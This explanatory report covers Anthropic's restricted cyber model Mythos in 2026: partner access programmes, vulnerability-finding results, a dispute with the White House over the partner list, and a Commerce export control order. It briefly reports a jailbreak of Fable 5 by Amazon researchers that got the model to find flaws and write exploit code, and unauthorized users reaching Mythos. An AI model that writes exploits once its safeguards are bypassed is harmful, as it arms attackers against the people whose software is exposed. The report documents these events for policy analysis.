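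A small firm that writes software for a few thousand customers would fail Anthropic's test. It could apply to OpenAI, but would need someone able to describe its security work and use the results. Cost was also a barrier for small organisations. OpenAI now offers $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to local governments, community banks, nonprofits and others, according to its *Daybreak* page.

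Foreign defenders had to wait longer for access from Anthropic. None of the partners it named in April was foreign, although some of the unnamed ones may have been. Its June group was international. OpenAI's published terms did not limit Trusted Access to Americans, but a scheme based on government ID probably works better for people whose documents the checking company can verify, which would put defenders in some countries at a disadvantage.

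The two methods also have different weaknesses. With about 50 partners, Anthropic could examine each one closely, but it might easily overlook an organisation it had never heard of. Thousands of people could apply to OpenAI without an invitation. Their IDs showed who they were but were weak evidence of what they would do, so OpenAI relied more on monitoring and the threat of revoking access.

The companies' methods have since become more alike. By late May Anthropic had opened a Cyber Verification Program, which let security professionals apply to use its public models without some safeguards. In October it divided the program into three tiers, added Mythos 5.1, and moved the Glasswing partners into a tier called Specialized Access. Vetted applicants can now get Mythos 5.2 the same way.

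### What the partners found

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, about halfway through the 90 days. Its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they or Anthropic rated high or critical in severity, and most partners had found hundreds each. Several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

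Anthropic did not say how many of the partners' 10,000 findings anyone had checked. It gave much more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, in which Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible flaws. The table shows what happened to those the model rated high or critical.

| Stage, by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by outside security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
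| Turned out to be real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

About nine in ten of the checked flaws were real. Only 62% of those checked deserved a high or critical rating, so the model overrated many of them. The 530 reports include some that maintainers had asked to receive without waiting for a check.

Maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic had sent many of the reports recently and may have missed some repairs, but it acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers, often volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down.

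These results support giving early access to organisations that can repair what they find. Customers of Claude Security, which then ran on a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributed this largely to companies fixing their own code. A skilled independent researcher with Mythos Preview might have found as many flaws, but would have had to wait for maintainers to deal with them.

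### How large the jump was

Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that by late May some security specialists thought the alarm over Mythos was excessive. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored similarly to Mythos on several tests and that its release had not led to disaster.

The research group Epoch AI collected the public evidence in June. Its paper *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills and reaches a different conclusion about each.

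To measure skill at exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one score and compared models with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the models is uncertain. Some of the tests on which the models had looked equal used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one partners received. Others were so easy that both models scored close to the maximum.

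The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Across 21 well-known organisations, the number of publicly recorded high and critical vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given its partners up to $100 million to spend on searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws given the same budget. The security startup AISLE reported that even small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

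Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better than those earlier tools. Because curl is a single project that had already been searched so thoroughly, this result is weak evidence about how the model performs on others. Epoch AI concluded that the model's clearest advantages in searching were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered, both of which save people time.

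Organisations excluded from Glasswing missed less if public models can find most of the same flaws. A small firm could still do much of the work with those models, but would have more false alarms to sort through. The larger advance was in writing exploits, where attackers pose a greater risk and the case for restricting access is stronger.

### How governments got access

Anthropic told US officials about Mythos before the launch. According to the Miami Herald, it briefed senior officials across the government on everything the model could do. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that Clark had publicly confirmed the administration knew. Some government organisations also tested the model, but Anthropic did not name them. Anthropic did not say in its launch announcement whether officials had seen the list of partners.

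Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon made it awkward for federal agencies to get the model. The military wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow it to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February the Pentagon moved to cut Anthropic off as a "supply chain risk" and ordered military contractors to remove the company's software from their military work. Anthropic challenged this in court and could still do business with the rest of the government.

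Axios reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview even though the agency is part of the Defense Department. One of the sources said the NSA was among the organisations that Anthropic had not named. British intelligence agencies said they had access through the AI Security Institute.

Civilian agencies also asked for access. The Treasury wanted to look for flaws in its own software, and the energy and finance departments had industries to protect. The White House discussed terms with Anthropic, and its budget office told agencies it was looking into the matter, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. One official accused the company of using "fear tactics" to win support in government. On 17 April, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the White House chief of staff and the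 Treasury Secretary to discuss government use of the model, among other things.

In late April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, still had no access to the model, although some other agencies were already using it. Anthropic's test of importance may partly explain this, since it is based on an organisation's own code and CISA mostly helps to protect other people's.

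Anthropic continued to brief officials in May. It met federal agencies' chief information officers on 7 and 8 May and members of the House Homeland Security Committee later that month, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026). In June, Kelley and DiMolfetta's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026) reported that agency technology leaders still had no clear direction from the White House on how to get the model or use it on their networks. Defense One (2026) described similar private complaints about the Office of the National Cyber Director. By early July, CISA was using Mythos to scan government code for bugs, according to three people familiar with the work cited in Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026). About three months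 earlier, the first companies had announced that they were using it to scan their own code.

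## The dispute over widening access to Mythos, April to June 2026

Three weeks after launching Project Glasswing, Anthropic proposed more than doubling the number of partners, and the White House objected. In early June the company announced an even larger expansion, which it said followed weeks of collaboration with the US government. Officials later complained that they had agreed to only 111 organisations and that about 50 others had received access before the officials heard about them. One of these was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Most of this account comes from anonymous officials and anonymous people close to Anthropic, who contradict each other on several points.

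### The April objection

In late April, Anthropic proposed letting about 70 more organisations use Mythos Preview, which would have brought the total to about 120. Administration officials told the company they opposed the plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report, which the Hindustan Times also ran as *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. An official who asked not to be named confirmed the objection to Bloomberg on the night of 29 April, as Lowenkron and Anderson reported in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*.

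The Journal's sources gave two reasons. Officials had concerns about security, which the sources did not spell out. One person added that some officials doubted whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve that many organisations without slowing the government's own use of the model.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos without permission on the day Anthropic launched Glasswing, and had used it regularly since. Anthropic said it was investigating. It is unclear whether officials had this incident in mind, but it must have made it harder for Anthropic to argue that it could safely manage 120 partners.

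Because Anthropic hosts the model, new partners would compete for computing power with the NSA and other agencies that use it. When demand exceeds supply, users have to wait or the developer has to ration access. Anthropic had recently made deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom for more capacity, but it would take time to come online. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, was among those who had speculated that the launch was small partly because Anthropic was short of computing power.

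Even a real shortage would have been a weak reason to refuse the new partners altogether. As the Journal noted, AI companies can give some customers priority, so Anthropic could have served government agencies first.

Anthropic declined to comment to Bloomberg, but a spokesperson told Axios that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was having "collaborative conversations with the government on bringing additional parties in". Axios published the statement on 1 May in *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The statement was on the record, unlike the objection, but it did not address the security concern.

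None of these reports mentions a legal power that officials could have used to block the plan. Anthropic nevertheless announced no new partners for another month. It had reasons not to defy the White House, as it was fighting the Pentagon in two court cases and trying to repair relations with the rest of the administration. Those relations were fragile, and in the week before the Journal's report the administration had abruptly dropped Collin Burns, an Anthropic researcher who was about to take over a government office that evaluates leading AI models. One person told the Journal that top officials had not known about the appointment and did not want someone from a leading AI company in that job.

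### The expansion of 2 June

On 2 June Anthropic announced access to Mythos for about 150 more organisations, more than twice the number officials had opposed adding in April. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the total at about 200 and reported that Anthropic would not name the new organisations. Their countries included South Korea, Japan, India, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and eight in Europe, according to Edaily, a South Korean business newspaper.

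Anthropic wrote that the expansion followed "several weeks of close collaboration" with its existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. This is weaker than saying the government had approved the list of new partners, since the same sentence names maintainers and security firms, which had presumably given advice and could not have vetoed a new partner. But any reader would assume that officials at least knew who was joining.

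Officials had some reason to expect that too. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already consulted US security agencies in April, when it extended access from the launch partners to about 40 more organisations.

It is uncertain how many of the 150 were using the model by 2 June. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first, so some were probably still waiting. If officials are right, about 50 organisations that they had never reviewed already had access.

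### A list of 111, then about 50 more

The Washington Post published the officials' version on 15 June, three days after a Commerce Department export control order led Anthropic to take its newest models offline. The article, *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust*, relied on two White House officials and a person close to Anthropic, all speaking anonymously. The White House declined to comment.

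The officials described the following sequence:

1. Several weeks earlier, Anthropic gave the administration a list of 111 organisations due to receive access to Mythos. Officials reviewed the list and signed off on it.
2. Anthropic later disclosed that the list had grown and that roughly 50 more organisations already had access.
3. For days, the company did not say who they were. Senior officials began to consider using export controls to take the technology back.
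4. Anthropic handed over the names, and officials found a South Korean telecoms company that they suspected of having ties to China.
5. Anthropic revoked that company's access.

One official said, "They expanded it too far and wide." The Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA wanted to go ahead with export controls, but others in the administration thought that was too drastic.

Other outlets' retellings of the story differed on whether Anthropic had already given the 111 organisations access. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* described them as organisations that Anthropic was planning to add, and Herrera and Nolan also wrote that they "would" get access. Kim (2026), in *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China*, wrote that Anthropic had already granted it. If Kim were right, Anthropic would have told officials about the decision after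 carrying it out, instead of giving them a chance to object first.

The original article supports the second reading, because it describes the 111 organisations as "slated to receive" access. Kim's version is a machine-translated summary of that article and adds no reporting on this point. So the 111 were probably still waiting for access when officials saw their names, and the officials' complaint was about the other 50.

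The totals also fit this reading. Adding 111 and 50 gives 161 new organisations, reasonably close to the "approximately 150" that Anthropic announced. Including the original 50 or so brings the total to about 211, close to Bloomberg's figure of 200. If the list of 111 had included the original partners, there would have been only about 111 new organisations and about 161 in total, which fits neither figure. So it looks as if nearly a third of the organisations in the June expansion were not on the list that officials reviewed. This is only an inference from round numbers, because neither side has published the lists.

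The Post did not say when Anthropic disclosed the further 50. If it did so before 2 June, Anthropic claimed close collaboration with the government while officials were waiting for names or had just received them. If it did so afterwards, officials could have noticed the problem by comparing the 150 organisations in the announcement with the 111 they had cleared.

Gizmodo also noted the Post's disclosure that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the newspaper. Amazon's warning about a jailbreak of Fable 5 had set off the events that led to the June order, so a story blaming an earlier lapse by Anthropic was convenient for Amazon. This is a reason for some caution about how the Post weighed the causes of the order. The ownership matters less for the basic facts, since people close to Anthropic confirmed that the company had given a telecoms firm access and then withdrawn it.

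### SK Telecom

The Post did not name the telecoms company, but Wired identified it as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *미, 앤트로픽 AI 수출 통제 이유로 K통신사 거론 촉각* reported that SK Telecom was the only one of the country's three big operators to have officially obtained access to Mythos. LG Uplus said it had never applied, and KT said it had no connection to the matter.

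SK Telecom also invested $100 million in Anthropic in August 2023 and still holds about 0.3%, according to *SK Telecom Moves to Join Anthropic's 'Glasswing' Security Consortium* (Ko, 2026). It had given up an attempt to join Glasswing and then revived it. On 2 June, the day of Anthropic's announcement, it told Ko that talks were continuing and "nothing has been decided yet".

The next day South Korea's science ministry confirmed that the Korea Internet & Security Agency, a public body, had joined Glasswing alongside major Korean companies, Reuters reported in *South Korea secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says*. SK Telecom made its own membership public on 4 June and said it was testing the model under strict rules, according to Digital Today.

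Tom's Hardware reported that the White House asked Anthropic to remove SK Telecom soon after the expansion, and that Anthropic complied immediately. The removal came before the order of 12 June, so if SK Telecom got access only around the time it announced it, the company had the model for little more than a week at most.

This is hard to reconcile with the account of Herrera and Nolan's source close to Anthropic, who said on or before 18 June that the request to cut off a "global telecommunications company" had come several weeks earlier. That would put the request in May or very early June, before SK Telecom said it had joined. Perhaps SK Telecom was already using Mythos while it told reporters that nothing was settled, or perhaps the source was vague about dates.

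#### The alleged ties to China

The White House told Axios that the organisation had "direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party", a claim that appears in Axios' *They screwed us*. Officials published no evidence for it. The public record shows a long but now fairly small business relationship with China Unicom, a state-owned operator:

| Year | SK Telecom's business in China |
|---|---|
| 2004 | Sets up UNISK, a joint venture with China Unicom |
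| 2006 | Invests $1 billion in China Unicom bonds, which later convert into a stake of about 6.6% |
| 2009 | Sells the stake for $1.3 billion |
| 2024 | Earns about $1.9 million in China, where it has seven employees |
| 2025 | Reports a remaining investment in UNISK worth roughly $17 million |

Tom's Hardware took these figures partly from the company's annual report and its filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Officials may have cared more about the partner than the amounts. heise online's *Anthropic* explains that the US government has restricted investment in China Unicom over alleged ties to the Chinese military, and that the American telecoms regulator has shut it out of the US network. All three South Korean operators also reportedly use equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei in their fixed-line networks, which Kyunghyang Shinmun mentioned as another possible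 cause of suspicion.

Tom's Hardware attributes the concern mainly to the parent company, SK Group, whose businesses have large interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy. But SK hynix, the group's chipmaker, got access to Mythos in the same expansion, and none of these reports mentions a demand to remove it. It is odd that officials singled out SK Telecom if they objected to the group's Chinese business as a whole. They may have had intelligence about SK Telecom that they could not publish, or considered a telecoms network a more serious risk.

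SK Telecom rejected the anonymous allegation on the record. In a statement quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*, the company said that the claims were unconfirmed and that there was "no basis for considering our company to be linked with China". It did not say whether it had lost access to Mythos.

Anthropic seems to have stayed on good terms with SK Telecom. It named the company among its local partners when it opened an office in Seoul on 17 June and signed a memorandum with the science ministry.

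#### What access could have given China

SK Telecom would not have received the model's weights, but China could still have benefited from the company's access. Someone working for the Chinese government could have used SK Telecom's account to look for flaws in other people's software, or to collect the model's answers in large numbers and train a cheaper model to imitate them, a technique called distillation.

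On 13 June, Albergotti (2026) had raised both the security risk and distillation in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. One anonymous person told him that the White House suspected a China-linked group of having accessed Mythos, but he could not establish which group or how it had gained access. This suggested a break-in, whereas two days later officials cited by the Post described a customer to which Anthropic itself had given access. None of these accounts includes evidence that anyone in China used the model through SK Telecom.

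### Where the accounts conflict

Officials and people close to Anthropic agree that the company gave a telecoms firm access to Mythos and later took it away, but they disagree about most of the circumstances. Everyone cited in this table spoke anonymously.

| Point in dispute | White House side | People close to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the further 50 | Anthropic did not supply them for days | Anthropic did not withhold a partner's name, and shared it with "national security partners" |
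| The expansion in general | Anthropic went beyond the list that officials had reviewed | Anthropic always worked closely with the government on expanding access |
| First threat of export controls | A couple of weeks before the June order, when officials learned about the telecoms firm | 12 June, after Amazon's warning about Fable 5 |

The disagreement about names may be partly a misunderstanding. The person close to Anthropic told the Post about the name of "a partner", in the singular, and may have meant only the telecoms firm. The "national security partners" who received the name could have been officials at an agency such as the NSA, in which case the White House might not have learned it for several days. Anthropic was dealing with many parts of the government at once, and none of these accounts identifies an office in charge of the list. This explanation is speculative, and it would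 not excuse Anthropic if the White House had asked for all 50 names and had to wait.

The threat of export controls matters more. If Anthropic removed the firm because officials asked, a voluntary arrangement had worked, at least after someone noticed the problem. If it acted only under threat, officials had needed legal power to get a customer removed, and would have had good reason to doubt any later promise of cooperation.

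Of the outlets cited here, only Axios reports an early threat, citing the White House. It also quotes a source close to Anthropic who said the company revoked access without being threatened. According to Tom's Hardware, Wired found that officials had not threatened export controls when they asked for SK Telecom's removal.

The Post's two officials did not describe a threat either. They said their colleagues "began to consider" export controls, which can happen entirely inside the government. Both were harshly critical of Anthropic and would have had every reason to mention a warning that the company had ignored or given in to. Three days later, the newspaper's *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) again said only that officials had considered the controls, that Anthropic had revoked the firm's access, and that the administration had then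 held off.

Officials probably discussed export controls among themselves and did not clearly threaten Anthropic with them until 12 June. A participant could easily have later remembered those discussions as a threat. But someone might also have warned Anthropic by phone without its side recognising the warning, and this is hard to rule out without documents or named witnesses.

Accounts also differ on how much the episode contributed to the June order. Officials who spoke to the Post said they saw Amazon's warning as the latest in a series of lapses. One of them said the administration would lift the controls once Anthropic had accounted for everyone who had received Mythos and had strengthened the safeguards on Fable 5. An Anthropic spokesperson told Albergotti that the White House had not brought up Chinese access in its talks with the company about the jailbreak and the export controls.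 These accounts can both be true, since officials can act for a reason they do not mention to the other side. If so, Anthropic would have spent those first talks arguing about the jailbreak while officials were also concerned about its list of partners.

### What Anthropic owed the government

In early June, no export control required Anthropic to get officials' approval before adding partners. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that no such controls restricted access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 until 12 June. The same was apparently true of Mythos Preview, the version Glasswing partners had been using, since officials said they had debated whether to impose controls. State and European laws place separate duties on AI developers, but officials did not rely on them.

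Administration officials relied on the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, the same day Anthropic announced its new partners. They told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the order, and one told the Post that the company had not complied with its voluntary testing regime. This argument is weak as applied to the partner list. When the controls were imposed on 12 June, Axios described the order as voluntary, and *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (Axios, 2026) reported that it explicitly ruled out mandatory government licensing. The order also gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to decide how to identify the models that needed extra scrutiny. Anthropic could not have followed a procedure that did not exist yet, and it had already drawn up its list of new partners by the time Trump signed the order.

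Officials also said they had set expectations in advance. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that multiple sources told Fox Business the government had made clear to Anthropic that its next release would be the first test case for the order. That release was Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, so the warning, if officials gave it, was about testing new models. It does not show that they had told Anthropic to submit every new user of the old model.

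A contract could also have required Anthropic to notify the government before widening access, but its testing agreement with CAISI does not appear to have covered customer lists. Anthropic may have made private commitments in its negotiations with other agencies. The officials who accused it of bad faith had an obvious reason to mention any such commitments, but did not.

In its public statements, Anthropic described what it was doing but made no promises about the future. In May it said it was having conversations about "bringing additional parties in", and in June it said it had collaborated on the expansion. It did not say in either statement that it would wait for an answer, or that it would come back if the list changed.

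Even so, officials had good reason to expect to see the further 50 names. When they objected to 70 new partners in April, Anthropic held off announcing any, then let them review a list of organisations before giving those organisations access. This led officials to think of their consent as part of the process. People outside the US government had the same impression. Ko wrote on 2 June that joining a group like Glasswing reportedly required American approval. An official at OpenAI's Korean office answered "Of course" when Ko's newspaper asked whether Washington had agreed to South Korea joining OpenAI's own security scheme.

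Much depends on what officials agreed to when they signed off on the 111. They may have understood the list as a limit, which would require Anthropic to ask again before adding anyone. Anthropic may have understood it as one batch in a programme it had openly said it wanted to expand, with officials free to object to particular names. Anthropic's quick removal of the telecoms firm is consistent with this second reading. Nobody has published the terms of the sign-off, and quite possibly nobody wrote any down.

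On the available evidence, Anthropic violated a reasonable expectation but no law or known agreement. Because it had called the model too dangerous for general release, it should probably have foreseen how officials would react to 50 unfamiliar names.

Anthropic became more explicit after the government lifted the controls. In a statement that MLex (2026) summarised on 1 July, the company said it would "coordinate with the government to expand access" to its other Glasswing partners in the United States and abroad. It did not say who would decide if it and the government disagreed about a partner.

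## The export control order of June 2026

Until 12 June 2026, officials could only ask Anthropic to limit access to Mythos. That evening the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. The licence requirement lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful.

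### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners on Tuesday 9 June. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and its own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch. No law required the government to approve the release, but a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that it had done so, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

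Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. Amazon, including its chief executive, Andy Jassy, was in contact with the government about the finding before the order, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026).

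The two sides disagree about what happened next. An administration official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* said officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said officials had asked the company to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, but it refused. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the administration first contacted the company on 12 June. If so, Anthropic had less than a day to respond before the letter arrived.

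Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on a Friday and had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it didn't comply. Anthropic disputed the government's reasons but shut off both models that night. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

### How a nationality rule shut out everyone

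The order covered any "foreign person", which in export law means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any company or other body not incorporated in the United States. It did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

A user's location would not have helped much. The internet address and credit card of a Canadian programmer in San Francisco don't show whether the programmer is a permanent resident. Business customers are harder to check, because their software often connects many people through a single account. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned that companies might have to trace every internal tool and automated system that could send a request to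 a controlled model. An American firm with one foreign contractor could have broken the rule even if no one logged in to Claude directly.

Anthropic had only 90 minutes to act and faced possible criminal penalties, so a complete shutdown was its safest choice. It is less clear that both models had to stay off for two weeks. OpenAI was already checking government IDs for its security programme, and Mythos 5 had few enough partners that Anthropic could have asked each one to restrict it to American staff. ID checks on Fable's hundreds of millions of users, however, would have taken a long time. Reddie (2026), a security researcher at Berkeley, noted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that a full shutdown might also have served a political purpose, though nobody has produced evidence that this was Anthropic's motive.

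The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that this could keep some of the researchers best able to repair the safeguards from working on them.

#### The NSA and allied governments

Parts of the National Security Agency also lost access to Mythos 5, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 23 June in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*. The agency protects the government's most sensitive networks and could use the model to find flaws in them. It employs only US citizens, so the nationality rule did not require Anthropic to cut off its staff. They may have lost access because Anthropic had turned the model off for every customer. Defense One ran the same report as *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, which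 attributes the loss to the White House, while the Nextgov headline links it to the Pentagon's separate dispute with Anthropic.

The UK AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was still evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, so the order cut off some of the people most likely to find further weaknesses.

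### The legal mechanism

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown examined in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US law on exports of civilian technology with military uses. This provision lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

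The other provision is in the Export Administration Regulations, the rules that the Bureau of Industry and Security enforces under the Act. It applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The Bureau can then send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on that company. It does not have to publish a draft rule or invite comments first. The Bureau had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

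Two terms in the letter determined how far it reached:

- An *individually validated licence* is permission that the Bureau grants to a particular applicant for a particular transaction. Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for one before any export. This suits a manufacturer shipping a machine to a known buyer, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could hardly describe each of them in an application.
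- A *deemed export*, made to a foreign person inside the United States, counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Showing controlled designs to a Canadian engineer in California, for example, counts as an export to Canada.

The order relied on the military intelligence provision, which concerns a short list of countries, but Lutnick applied the licence requirement worldwide. A lawyer in Ottawa therefore needed the same permission as an intelligence officer in Beijing. Mayer Brown found that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but that using this provision against every foreign person was "without precedent". Officials could reply that a ban limited to China would do little, because a Chinese agency can easily use an account in another country. That is a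 reasonable argument for a wide rule, though it would justify worldwide controls on almost any online service.

Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House also asked about the procedure in a letter to Lutnick, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) released on 18 June. They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for identifying emerging technologies, and if not, what allowed it to skip that process. They also asked what evidence supported the finding about military intelligence, whether the department had judged other developers' models by the same standard, and when it had first told Anthropic of its concerns.

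### Whether remote use is an export

The main legal objection is that Anthropic had exported nothing, because the model weights stay on its servers. Rozenshtein thought the weights fit export law most clearly, because they are the technology itself, but a control on weights alone would have affected only the foreign employees who handle them.

The Bureau's past guidance supports the objection. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export if they do not receive the underlying technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and the Bureau still had them on its website in June 2026. In a 2016 rule, the Bureau added that theoretical or potential access to technology does not count as releasing it.

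A bill in Congress also suggests that the Bureau lacks authority over remote access to controlled items. The Remote Access Security Act would grant that authority, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by the end of June. House members would have had little reason to pass it if they thought the Bureau already had that authority.

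The first of the government's two main replies is based on distillation, which means training a cheaper model on another model's answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers let a rival copy what the model can do, access might count as transferring the technology. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, objects that the Bureau treats ordinary software differently. Programmers write source code, which a computer converts into object code that it can run. A skilled person can partly reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rules exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of laborious copying does not make sharing a program an export, even when the user possesses the program, it would be odd for that possibility to make chatbot access one.

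Rozenshtein offers a better reply, based on the model's answers. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some cyberattack software is controlled. If Mythos explains to a foreign user how to build such software, the explanation may itself be controlled technology, and Anthropic has clearly released it to the user. This argument does not depend on whether the user received the model.

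The argument fits Mythos 5 fairly well because its vetted users can get detailed help with exploits. It fits Fable 5 less well because that model's safeguards are supposed to block such answers, so the government would have to show that the safeguards were inadequate. Even then, the argument would justify controls only on certain answers, while a ban on all foreign use would also block harmless requests, such as help with a spreadsheet. Lutnick's letter instead placed the licence requirement on the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

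Under the law in June, the objection is probably stronger than either reply, at least for Fable 5. Other legal routes also had problems. The Treasury's sanctions powers already cover some cloud services, but Congress has barred their use against "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggested that the Bureau could instead publish a temporary control that applied technical thresholds to all developers. That would have been fairer to Anthropic, but the Bureau would still have needed authority over remote use.

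### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

The only known challenge to the order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers. It sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's authority under the 2018 Act and asking the court to cancel it. Some of Legion's developers were Canadians working in Canada, and the company said that losing Fable 5 had caused "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. Arthur Rothrock, its chief executive, worried that officials could do the same to another developer, as Business Standard reported in *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

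Anthropic did not join the case, and thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter. It had good reason to avoid court, since a lawsuit could have taken months, while officials could restore access at any time.

Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* on 7 July that Legion dropped its claims after the government withdrew the order. The court therefore never decided whether remote use is an export, and the government can make the same argument again.

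Two later rulings on Anthropic concerned what the military may buy and did not test the export order. In August a federal judge struck down the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In September a divided appeals court sided with the Pentagon in a related case, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

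### Whether the order was proportionate

Anthropic's main complaint was that the government had recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a minor weakness. The company tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report and found that several less capable ones could also identify them. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If Anthropic is right, Chinese intelligence could have got anything this weakness offered from a Chinese model.

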